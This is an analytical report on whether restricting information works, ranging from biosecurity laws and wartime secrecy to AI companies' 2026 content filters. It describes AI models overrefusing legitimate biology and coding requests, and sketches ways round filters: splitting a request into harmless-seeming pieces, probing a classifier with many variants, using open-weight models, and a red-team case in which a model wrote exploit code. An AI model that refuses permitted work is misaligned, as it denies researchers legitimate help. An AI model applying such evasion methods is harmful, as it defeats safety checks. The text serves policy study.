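Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for damage in the published literature on anthrax and Ebola. They divided the number of research papers by the US funding for work on each organism, and did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws did not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, gives the figures, from which the last column follows:

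| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper rose too, so the laws can't explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and only 1.5 times for Ebola.

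Funding for select agent research rose sharply after 2001, as did the numbers of papers, authors and participating organisations. More than one prominent scientist publicly announced that they would give up this research rather than comply with the new rules, but publication records show more newcomers arriving. Many of the newcomers did not stay, and turnover was higher than among *Klebsiella* researchers. Morse points out that some may have been graduate students who moved on after finishing their degrees.

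Joint papers between American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola. They became less common for anthrax, but only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. This is strange if the laws were to blame, because they should have hindered work with live, virulent bacteria the most. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, a news report on the study, Grant says that American laboratories collaborated less with foreign ones on both organisms, but the study's summary contradicts this for Ebola.

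Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the select agent programme, and had co-chaired the committee behind the original 1990s rules. That gave him a reason to defend the rules, but his objections to the cost figures are good. Dias and colleagues did not account for the kind of research scientists were doing, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the expense of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Universities were also making researchers pay more of their salaries from grants, although this probably affected *Klebsiella* research as well.

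The sudden increase in funding could also have reduced the number of papers per dollar. A new laboratory may take years to publish anything, and a grant to develop a vaccine may produce few papers even if it succeeds. The fivefold increase in cost per paper is therefore better evidence that the field changed than that the rules caused the change.

The researchers were sure that the rules slowed them down. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that clearance to enter a top-security laboratory took her about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months just to start training in a lower-security one. She had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. The soldier's body had gone to a German research institute for study. Some of these delays came from the Army's own rules and from foreign laws.

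Such problems appear to have been common but not universal. In 2004 and 2005, just over 20% of select agent researchers surveyed said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had used research money for security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4% of respondents agreed that the government should regulate these agents. Neither complaints nor approval show how much research the rules prevented, because a scientist can support a rule and still lose a lot of time to it.

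### Wikipedia readers after the Snowden leaks

Most people who use a chatbot are looking something up, so studies of readers may be a closer guide to their behaviour than studies of firms and laboratories. In June 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden about NSA online surveillance. Wikipedia articles remained open and legal to read, but readers now had reason to think that their reading might be monitored.

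Jonathon Penney tested whether they stayed away in a 2016 article for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism terms on a US government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He then added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in total. His model fits one straight line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after:

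views = a + b·(month) + c·(after June 2013) + d·(months since June 2013)

The term "after June 2013" is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards, so c measures the sudden change and d measures any change in the trend.

Monthly views of the sensitive articles suddenly dropped by 995,085, or more than 30%. But two wars in Gaza had distorted the trend by sending huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%, and views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month. English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% in the same test, so roughly 10 percentage points of the drop were specific to the sensitive articles.

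Penney also asked 415 people online how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney found this noteworthy because it exceeded the ratings for his other questions, such as whether reading about the topic could get them into trouble. But it is below the midpoint of 3, so on average respondents leaned towards reading anyway.

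Other studies of the same event found smaller or shorter effects. Penney cites Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, who found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms, and Sören Preibusch, who found that changes in privacy behaviour on Bing and elsewhere "faded quickly".

### The dispute over Penney's method

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised Penney's care but noted that he had counted only views from desktop computers. Readers were moving to phones at the time, and a gradual shift could explain much of the long decline, though not a sudden drop in one month. The shift also weakens Penney's comparison with Wikipedia's overall traffic, which he describes as covering all platforms.

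The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later relied on Penney's analysis in a lawsuit against the NSA. The Justice Department hired a statistician to respond to the analysis. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he found that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013 and 11 had it after the leaks. He argued that the leaks could not have caused declines that had already begun.

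This objection is weaker than it sounds, because one big news story can determine an article's busiest month, and an article that peaked in 2012 could still have lost readers because of the leaks. Salzberg also complained that only half of the monthly totals fell inside the model's 95% confidence band. Such a band usually shows uncertainty about the trend line. If this one does, 95% of the monthly totals need not fall inside it.

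Salzberg's better objection is that the model assumes a single break in June 2013. If readers had started to leave in April, the model would still place the change in June. Penney could test this by moving the assumed break to other months and checking whether June stands out. Salzberg also found that the comparison articles had followed different trends before the leaks, so they were a poor guide to what would have happened without the leaks.

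Salzberg added figures up to 2018 and found no long-term decline. This is evidence against a permanent effect, but Wikimedia's newer data can include phone views, which would hide a fall in desktop reading if he used those totals. *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (Penney, 2019) called Salzberg's analysis flawed. The evidence fits a modest, fairly brief drop in reading about sensitive topics much better than a lasting one.

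### What AI users have done so far

Users of a strict AI model may hold back questions because the model might refuse to answer or the company might keep a record of what they asked. Anthropic's rule of keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days led some organisations that test AI models to change their behaviour.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private test questions in June 2026 because of this rule. One of them, the ARC Prize Foundation, declined to run its verified ARC-AGI reasoning tests on Fable 5, but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

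These organisations gave up a harmless activity and said why, which is better evidence than a complaint. But they had an unusual reason to be careful, since a private test loses its value if an AI developer can train on the questions. A drug company with unpublished results might have a similar worry, but a student with a question about flu vaccines would not. The evaluators' decision shows that keeping records can deter some customers, but it doesn't show how many ordinary users hold back.

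Biologists and chemists can't get full use of the strongest models. When Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, it said researchers in these two fields would still be limited to its weaker Opus models. The company had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was setting up with the US government, and expected to admit more.

There would be a chilling effect if biologists later stopped asking Fable even the questions it would now answer. Being blocked by a model is not enough in itself, since a biologist may ask Opus the same question and get a good answer. The high refusal rates on medical and scientific tests make a chilling effect plausible, but those tests didn't measure what users did after a refusal.

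Chilling can also make a filter look better than it is. Suppose that 1,000 biologists each ask a model ten questions a week, and the filter wrongly blocks 30% of the questions, or 3,000 a week. If half of the biologists give up on the model, mistaken blocks fall to 1,500 a week, although the filter is no more accurate. Complaints may fall too, because people who have stopped using the model have less reason to complain.

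None of this is causal evidence that AI gates change what people ask, but AI companies are well placed to produce some. Anthropic greatly reduced Fable 5's biology refusals in August 2026. It could compare how biologists' use of the model changed after the update with how historians' use changed, since the filter had rarely interrupted historians. If biologists had been holding back, their use should have grown more. The increase might take months, because people who have given up on a model may not notice the change.

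Such a study could borrow from Gross by checking whether the users with the most blocked questions changed their behaviour the most. It would also need to avoid the problems in Penney's study, for example by repeating the analysis with false dates for the update and accounting for other changes around the same time, such as a rival company's new model.

Even then, Anthropic's records could not show whether a biologist who stopped asking had switched to a competitor, found the answer in a textbook or dropped the project. A survey could reveal this, although people may not remember a question they gave up on months ago. Some of these users may also have had harmful plans, and for them the filter would have worked as intended.

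## How restricted information gets out anyway

Someone who cannot get an answer from one source will often look for another. They may piece it together from published material, discover it independently, or ask a model whose developer does not restrict it. Sometimes the refusal itself is a clue. These routes work even if nobody can fool the filter. People also bypass filters deliberately, by disguising a request or retraining a model they run themselves.

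### A hydrogen bomb article from public sources

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, commissioned a freelance journalist, Howard Morland, to write about the secrecy surrounding US nuclear weapons. Morland had no security clearance. He read encyclopedia entries and textbooks, toured weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission, and interviewed people who knew the field. He also persuaded a congressman to send the department questions about plutonium production. From this he worked out how he thought a hydrogen bomb functioned.

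Morland's draft reached the Energy Department in early 1979. Officials offered to help rewrite it without the secret parts, the editors refused, and the government sued. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act covered the article regardless of where Morland got his facts, and that individually harmless facts can become dangerous when someone selects and combines them. The magazine replied that anyone could have done the same research, including a foreign government's physicists.

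The court heard some of the evidence in private. Morland and the editors stayed away from those hearings because attending required security clearances that would have restricted what they could write afterwards. Their lawyers attended but could not share what they heard with them.

In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren blocked a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build a bomb from the article alone, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. A mistaken ban would infringe the magazine's right to publish, but he feared that mistakenly allowing the article could lead to nuclear war.

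While the magazine appealed, other people went looking for the same information. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report in the public part of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified it by mistake, and Warren did not accept its release as a reason to lift the injunction. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, described the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A small daily in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

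The injunction had held for about six months. The government had done better in 1950, when it asked *Scientific American* to change an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine agreed and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. In 1979 the government faced an unwilling publisher and a growing number of people who wanted to prove that the secret was already public.

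The lawsuit also made Morland's article more credible. Readers had little reason to trust a freelance journalist on bomb physics until government experts swore that he had revealed secrets. The experts did not vouch for every detail, though, and Morland published a correction in December.

A chatbot can do this kind of research much faster than Morland did. A filter can block the finished synthesis even though every fact in it is public, but if a user asks for the facts one at a time and combines them later, each exchange may look harmless. A company can find such a pattern only if it keeps records and examines an account's requests together, as Anthropic does with 30 days of Fable 5 traffic. Even then, it can't see what the user got from a library or a competitor's chatbot. Blocking the synthesis still offers some protection against beginners, because knowing which facts matter and how they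 fit together is a large part of expertise.

### The missing papers on fission

Physicists tried to keep their work on nuclear fission secret before any law required it. In early 1939, a few weeks after German chemists reported that they had split uranium, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on whether fission could sustain a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris declined and published its results. Szilard's American colleagues then saw no point in holding back theirs.

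A second attempt worked much better. In April 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that American journals let a committee check sensitive papers. The National Research Council set one up that spring under Luther Eisenhart, a mathematician at Princeton. When an editor had doubts about a paper on fission, he sent it to Breit, who circulated it to a small group of physicists and told the editor whether to publish.

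The journals recorded when they received each paper so that authors could still get credit for being first. In January 1941, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent *Physical Review* their report of the element now called plutonium, and the journal published it in 1946. The scheme was voluntary, and Henry Smyth praised scientists for their complete cooperation in his 1945 official history of the bomb project.

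This secrecy probably hindered German physicists. American researchers had found that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, but did not publish the measurement. A German team got a discouraging result from graphite that was not pure enough, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Cost and other considerations also influenced that choice.

Withholding fission research from publication alerted a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, to the work it was meant to hide. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to a discovery he had published in 1940. He found no response, and almost nothing on fission from the leading American and British researchers. Since they were unlikely to have all lost interest in such an exciting subject at once, Flyorov concluded that their work had become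 secret. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a bomb programme.

Stalin approved a programme that September. Flyorov's letter may not have made much difference, because Soviet spies had already obtained a British report on the bomb. Flyorov could tell from the missing papers only that the Americans took a bomb seriously, not how to build one.

### What a refusal gives away

A chatbot user might likewise learn from a refusal which ideas are dangerous. How much the user learns depends on how often the filter blocks dangerous requests compared with harmless ones. The calculation is the same as for a filter's precision, except that the base rate is replaced by the user's estimate, before the refusal, of how likely the idea is to be dangerous.

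Suppose a user thinks an idea has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests and 0.5% of harmless ones, a block should raise that estimate to about 95%. Real filters can be much less informative on difficult biology questions. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six publicly downloadable safety classifiers on 33 disguised threats and 40 legitimate research tasks. Llama Guard 4, the best at catching threats, flagged 76% of them but also 55% of the legitimate tasks. A block from it should raise the user's estimate from 10% to only about 13%.

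LatchBio also reports that the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific requests more often than disguised threats. On a test like that, a refusal is weak evidence that the request was harmless. People can therefore learn more about where the danger lies from an accurate filter's refusals than from those of a filter that constantly refuses honest researchers.

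Unlike a classifier's refusals, the silence Flyorov noticed came from people he knew to be experts with good reasons for it. A classifier usually detects a subject or a kind of help without assessing whether a plan would work, so it may block a hopeless plan for a weapon as readily as a good one. A user who gets a refusal mostly learns that the company restricts the subject, which may already be clear from its published policy.

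The risk is greater if people with access to secrets helped design the filter. Government specialists gave Anthropic the indicators for its nuclear classifier, so someone who tried many variations of a question might learn which details those specialists cared about. The company can limit this by watching for repeated attempts and making the indicators broader than the secrets.

A company could also hide its refusals by quietly giving a worse answer. That would mislead honest users, just as switching to a weaker model without telling them would. The tactic resembles the CIA's practice of withdrawing unclassified records to disguise which ones contained secrets. It might not fool a determined attacker, who could compare the answer with another model's. For most subjects, the company should tell users that a filter intervened and which broad subject triggered it, but not which phrase. A vaguer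 notice is easier to justify for the few filters based on secret information.

### Separate discoveries in cryptography

Secrecy also fails when somebody else makes the same discovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the encryption system now called RSA. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently invented the system in 1977. The method was already public when the NSA began its voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s.

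AI companies now face a similar problem. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers made these discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. Because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, patching existing software may not remove them.

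The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies said publicly on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

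The companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

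Anthropic had been more open about discoveries that posed less risk. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which it published in July 2026, described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Shortly before the December announcements, the company also published theoretical results on lattice cryptography, which underlies some post-quantum standards, after showing them to outside cryptographers and the government.

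Two separate finds make it less likely that either company was simply lucky. How much they show about other developers depends on whether the companies found the same weaknesses, which the statement leaves open. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching a sample, marking it, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second sample. The same method would give

total weaknesses ≈ (number A found × number B found) ÷ number both found

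If each company had found four weaknesses and three were the same, the estimated total would be about five. If only one was the same, it would be 16. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that all the weaknesses are equally easy to find. But either result would be bad for long-term secrecy, because a large overlap would suggest that another capable model would find the same weaknesses, and a small one would suggest that many others remain undiscovered.

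Although the companies are rivals, they hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same literature and have some of the world's strongest models. Their two discoveries are therefore weaker evidence about what a less advanced developer could find than about what a similar company could. They still suggest that how long the secret lasts depends largely on how soon others build comparable models, which will probably take months or a few years. A foreign intelligence agency may also have found the weaknesses already, and it would have no reason to announce them.

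The announcement gives other researchers a reason to search, much as the missing papers did for Flyorov. They know that weaknesses exist, that AI can find them and that the post-quantum standards are not affected. The NSA also published guidance telling operators of the most sensitive systems to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites. The agency did not say that anyone had broken these methods, and it had never approved them for such systems, so the list may reveal little about the discoveries. Saying nothing would have revealed less, but everyone else would have had less reason to replace weak cryptography quickly.

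### Models that anyone can download

A user whom one company's model refuses can try another's, and the BioTIER results showed that developers differ widely in what they refuse. Open-weight models are the hardest to control because the developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy, and the developer can no longer monitor what people ask, ban a user or withdraw the model.

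Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. This lag roughly indicates how long a filter on a closed model can keep an ability scarce. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in general ability in early 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on hacking tasks. Two later estimates appear in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Raschka (2026).

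| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months at release |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months in October |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |

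The lag grows every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so estimates depend on when they are made. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the October estimate. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai planned to release the weights in late August. If it did, the lag at release was about four to six months, similar to AISI's estimate for the previous version. The October figure therefore does not show that open-weight models were falling further behind. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

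AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity seems to have narrowed. None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. A company that restricts virus design therefore can't tell from them whether open-weight models will match its own within six months or take longer.

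An open-weight model may also refuse some requests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the model on its own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 cyber requests that had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning a known browser flaw into a working attack when CAISI didn't state a malicious purpose.

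GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the US models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so they may not have been useful.

The alternative can also cost less. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the older closed models that performed similarly.

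Blocking an answer on a closed model prevents harm only to the extent that the answer is better than what the user could get elsewhere. For the student's question about flu vaccines, that difference is zero. For work that only the newest models can do, it may be large, but it shrinks when a comparable open-weight model appears. Filtering the newest models can still remain useful indefinitely, because each new model adds abilities that open-weight models lack for a while. The estimates start from the public release of closed models, so an ability that a company keeps inside an unreleased model may stay scarce for longer.

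### When a delay is worth having

Information may be worth restricting even if it will get out in six months. The best recent example is in cybersecurity. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) defended Anthropic's decision to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. They say that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before GLM-5.3 brought similar abilities to everyone about five months later. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its policy worked. Their figure also counts flaws found, which may not all have been fixed. But the reasoning is sound if defenders get access first and can fix flaws faster than attackers get the tools.

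Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3's weights for a planned two weeks while it strengthened its controls and gave selected security partners early access. Two weeks may be enough to repair a few urgent flaws, but not to update old software across thousands of hospitals and factories.

Replacing cryptography takes longer. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. If the methods stay secret until the end of June, almost seven months after the announcement, the companies should be ready. But a June 2026 executive order gave US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. A seven-month delay would help them only if they sped up considerably. It also wouldn't protect messages that spies have already recorded, which they can decrypt whenever they get the means.

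Delay can prevent harm even when nobody uses the time to prepare. If free access to an ability would lead to one serious attack every two years on average, keeping it scarce for six months would prevent a quarter of an attack in expectation. This assumes that attackers don't carry out the same attacks later. It also leaves out the six months of legitimate work that honest users lose.

There is also evidence that restriction can last for years. Gross found that secret wartime patents largely stayed out of print until 1945, and the physicists' scheme succeeded over the same period. In both cases, most of the people who knew the secrets lived in countries at war and accepted restrictions they expected to be temporary. The inventors also faced prison for disclosing anything. Even so, Soviet spies got detailed information about the atomic bomb without using journals or patents.

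When only a few of an AI company's staff know a finding, as with the cryptographic methods, the company can restrict access, and competitors with the same finding may agree to stay quiet. Its position is much weaker when the answer is in published papers that its model learned from, or when a foreign developer offers a model that will answer. A competitor who releases model weights can defeat a filter, just as one unwilling laboratory in Paris defeated Szilard's first attempt.

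## How the boundary moves over time

What a gate blocks can change over the years even if nobody decides to change it. This drift has three possible causes. Rule drift happens when somebody rewrites the rule. Reviewer drift happens when reviewers apply the same rule more strictly or leniently than before. Material drift happens when the rule and how reviewers apply it stay the same, but authors submit different work or users ask different questions.

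### Judging old cases again

A board's overall block rate can't show which kind of drift has occurred. A hypothetical board blocked 100 of every 1,000 submissions ten years ago and blocks 90 now, so its standards seem to have barely changed. To check, the board asks today's reviewers to judge 1,000 old submissions twice, first under the old rule and then under the new one.

| Submissions | Rule | Reviewers | Blocked per 1,000 |
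|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Original | 100 |
| Old | Old | Today's | 80 |
| Old | New | Today's | 50 |
| New | New | Today's | 90 |

Each row shows the effect of changing one factor. Today's reviewers are more lenient (20 fewer blocks) and the new rule is looser (30 fewer), but people now submit much riskier work (40 more), so the total barely changes.

Reviewers who judge old cases again must not know which cases are old, because they may remember the original decision or try to agree with it. Officials accidentally ran a version of this test when they each censored the Rwanda memo differently, though nobody controlled for changes in their rules. The test is easier with software because a company can keep an old classifier and run it on new requests. If the classifier reads the protected model's internal activity, the company also has to keep the old version of that model.

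### Ratings creep in American films

Film ratings provide a long record of loosening standards, because anyone can still watch and score old films. In the United States, the big studios' trade association has run the rating system since 1968. Submission is voluntary, though many cinemas avoid unrated films. A board of parents watches each film and votes for the rating they think most American parents would choose. The ratings run from G (all ages) through PG, PG-13 and R (under-17s need an adult) to NC-17 (adults only). A producer who dislikes a rating can re-edit the film or appeal.

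Some of the rules leave little room for drift. A single use of one of the harshest sexual swearwords requires at least a PG-13 rating, and a second normally requires an R. The rule on violence depends much more on judgment. A PG-13 film may show violence, but generally not realistic violence that is extreme or persistent.

Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota, of the Harvard School of Public Health, compared ratings with content for films released between 1992 and 2003. They took content scores from websites that review films for parents, one of which grades sex, violence and profanity from 0 to 10. In 2004 they reported "ratings creep", meaning that later films tended to contain more of this material than earlier films with the same rating. But the websites' reviewers could have become more sensitive to violence over those years and given later films higher scores for similar scenes.

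Brad Bushman, Patrick Jamieson and colleagues largely avoided this problem in a 2013 study in *Pediatrics*, because their coders scored old and new films for the same project. The researchers sampled 945 films, 15 from the 30 most popular in each year from 1950 to 2012. The coders recorded whether each five-minute segment of a film contained violence and, for films since 1985, whether the violence involved guns. Gun violence in PG-13 films more than tripled between 1985 and 2012. At first, PG-13 films had about as much gun violence as G and PG films, but from 2009 they had at least as much as R films.

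Counting segments ignores context, so a bloodless laser fight counts the same as a realistic massacre, although the PG-13 rule treats them very differently. An R rating reduces a studio's teenage audience, which gives studios a reason to film long gunfights with little blood. If that explains the increase, the films changed but the raters' standards may not have. The board is also supposed to follow parents' current views, so its ratings should loosen if parents have become more relaxed about violence. The counts are therefore good evidence that PG-13 films contain more shooting, but weak evidence that raters have become careless.

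Watching violent scenes may make people more lenient. In an experiment that Daniel Romer and colleagues published in 2014, 1,000 parents watched a series of short violent or sexual scenes from popular films. After each scene, they gave the youngest age at which a child should see the film. For violence, the average age fell from 16.9 years after the first scene to 13.9 after the last. Professional raters watch far more scenes than these parents did, but the experiment measured a change within one sitting, which may wear off.

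### Public consultation in Britain

The British Board of Film Classification gives age ratings including U (suitable for all), PG, 12A, 15 and 18. Its staff apply published guidelines. Local councils have the legal power over cinemas but usually accept the board's ratings. The board revises the guidelines every four or five years after consulting the public. About 12,000 people took part before the 2024 revision. That revision somewhat relaxed the treatment of cannabis but tightened the treatment of some sex scenes and sexist insults.

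Consultation turns some of the drift into changes to the written rules, which people can see and argue about. British parents can look up what changed in 2024. The American board's standard can move with parents' opinions without a change in wording, so American parents have less to look up.

When a distributor resubmits an old film, the British board judges it under the current guidelines. The board refused to certify *The Texas Chain Saw Massacre* in 1975, but passed it uncut for adults in 1999. In 2024 it moved *Mary Poppins* from U to PG because of discriminatory language. British standards have loosened in some ways and tightened in others. These cases can't be used to measure reviewer drift, though, because the guidelines changed between reviews and distributors choose which films to resubmit.

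### Why secrecy orders rarely end

Officials who review secrets face very different pressures from film raters. A studio complains if a rating is too strict, but when an official keeps a harmless document secret, the people who could have used it often don't know it exists and so can't complain.

Suppose an official thinks that releasing a document has a probability q of causing trouble. The trouble would cost the country H and cost the official B in blame. Releasing the document is worth V to the public and v to the official. The country gains on average from release if

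q·H < V

but the official gains only if

q·B < v

An official usually gains almost nothing from releasing a secret, so even a tiny risk of harm is a reason to refuse. That risk usually falls as the secret ages, but an official who gains nothing from release still has no reason to act.

An expiry date on secrecy helps because material then becomes public if officials do nothing. In 1994 the US government had an estimated 1.5 billion pages of classified material at least 25 years old. President Clinton's 1995 order made such material public automatically unless an agency acted to keep it secret. Agencies declassified roughly 200 million pages a year in the late 1990s, compared with about 13 million a year before. Faster release also has risks. The Energy Department later found nuclear secrets in open files.

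Every reviewing agency had to agree before a wartime secrecy order could be lifted. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a peacetime order instead lapses after a year unless an agency decides that the national interest still requires it. But the Act suspends this limit during a war or national emergency. President Truman had declared an emergency in 1950, and its legal effects lasted so long that annual renewal did not really begin until 1979.

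Renewal has not kept the number of orders down. Nearly 2,400 were in force in 1951, 5,784 in fiscal 2017 and 6,057 in 2022. Between 2013 and 2017 the government imposed an average of 117 orders a year and lifted about 25, or roughly 0.4% of those in force. At that rate, half of the orders would still be in force after about 160 years. One inventor applied for a patent on a hand-operated cipher device in 1936, and the Patent Office did not issue it until 2000.

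Officials may have good reasons to renew orders, since most cover inventions made for the military or other agencies, and many of these may still be sensitive. Private inventors without government ties receive only about a dozen orders a year. But if renewal only takes a signature, it does little to offset the fear of blame. Renewal would probably work better if the agency had to give fresh reasons to an independent official, or pay for each extra year. The law lets inventors claim compensation, but it is hard to prove a loss on an invention that nobody was allowed to see.

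### Fable's filters from June to November 2026

AI companies face pressure to loosen their filters when customers complain about needless blocks, and to tighten them when governments and the press notice dangerous answers. Claude Fable 5's filters became stricter and then looser within three months.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, blocking almost all biology queries and many harmless cybersecurity ones. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

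Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the discovery was minor because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Even so, Anthropic worked with the government to train a stricter cybersecurity classifier, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company warned of extra false positives in coding, which Mercor later found. If Anthropic's account is right, the filter became stricter for every programmer because of an answer that gave attackers nothing new.

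On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology filter. Its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. The change mainly helped with health questions, teaching and clinical work, and left virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked.

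Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Users could now search source code for vulnerabilities, but the filter still blocked writing exploits, penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system) and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities. Attackers are more likely to search compiled programs because they often lack the source code. Requests about life-science research and development still went to Opus models.

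Customers had pushed for these changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, a company founder, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still sends many biology and cybersecurity queries to weaker models, according to its product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company had recently expanded its verified-access programmes for both fields. Restrictions in November therefore loosened most clearly for vetted users.

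Anthropic made most of these decisions itself, though the government forced the June suspension and helped with the July classifier. Experts commented on the August rewrite, but the company did not hold a public consultation like the British film board's.

### What the percentages leave out

The 60% figure combines a change in the rule with better accuracy. Fable 5's old rule deliberately blocked searches for vulnerabilities, so allowing them removes intended blocks as well as mistakes. Elsewhere in the same announcement, Anthropic describes the figure as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. That is a different measure, because interventions include correct blocks. The comparison is with Fable 5's "previous safeguards". If that means the July classifier, some of the improvement may just reverse the July tightening.

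The 85% figure is easier to interpret, but it is still an average. If everyday health questions had made up 85% of the blocked biology requests, the update could have unblocked all of them and left every virologist's request blocked. In September, Anthropic used the same percentage for a narrower category, harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

A looser filter may also let more harmful requests through. The company's figures for harmful requests were uneven:

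| Change | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| July, cybersecurity | More flags, with no figure | Amazon's technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| August, biology | About 85% fewer fallbacks | The filter "generally" still triggers, with no figure |
| September, cybersecurity | About 60% fewer false positives | Top score on a test of harmful examples |

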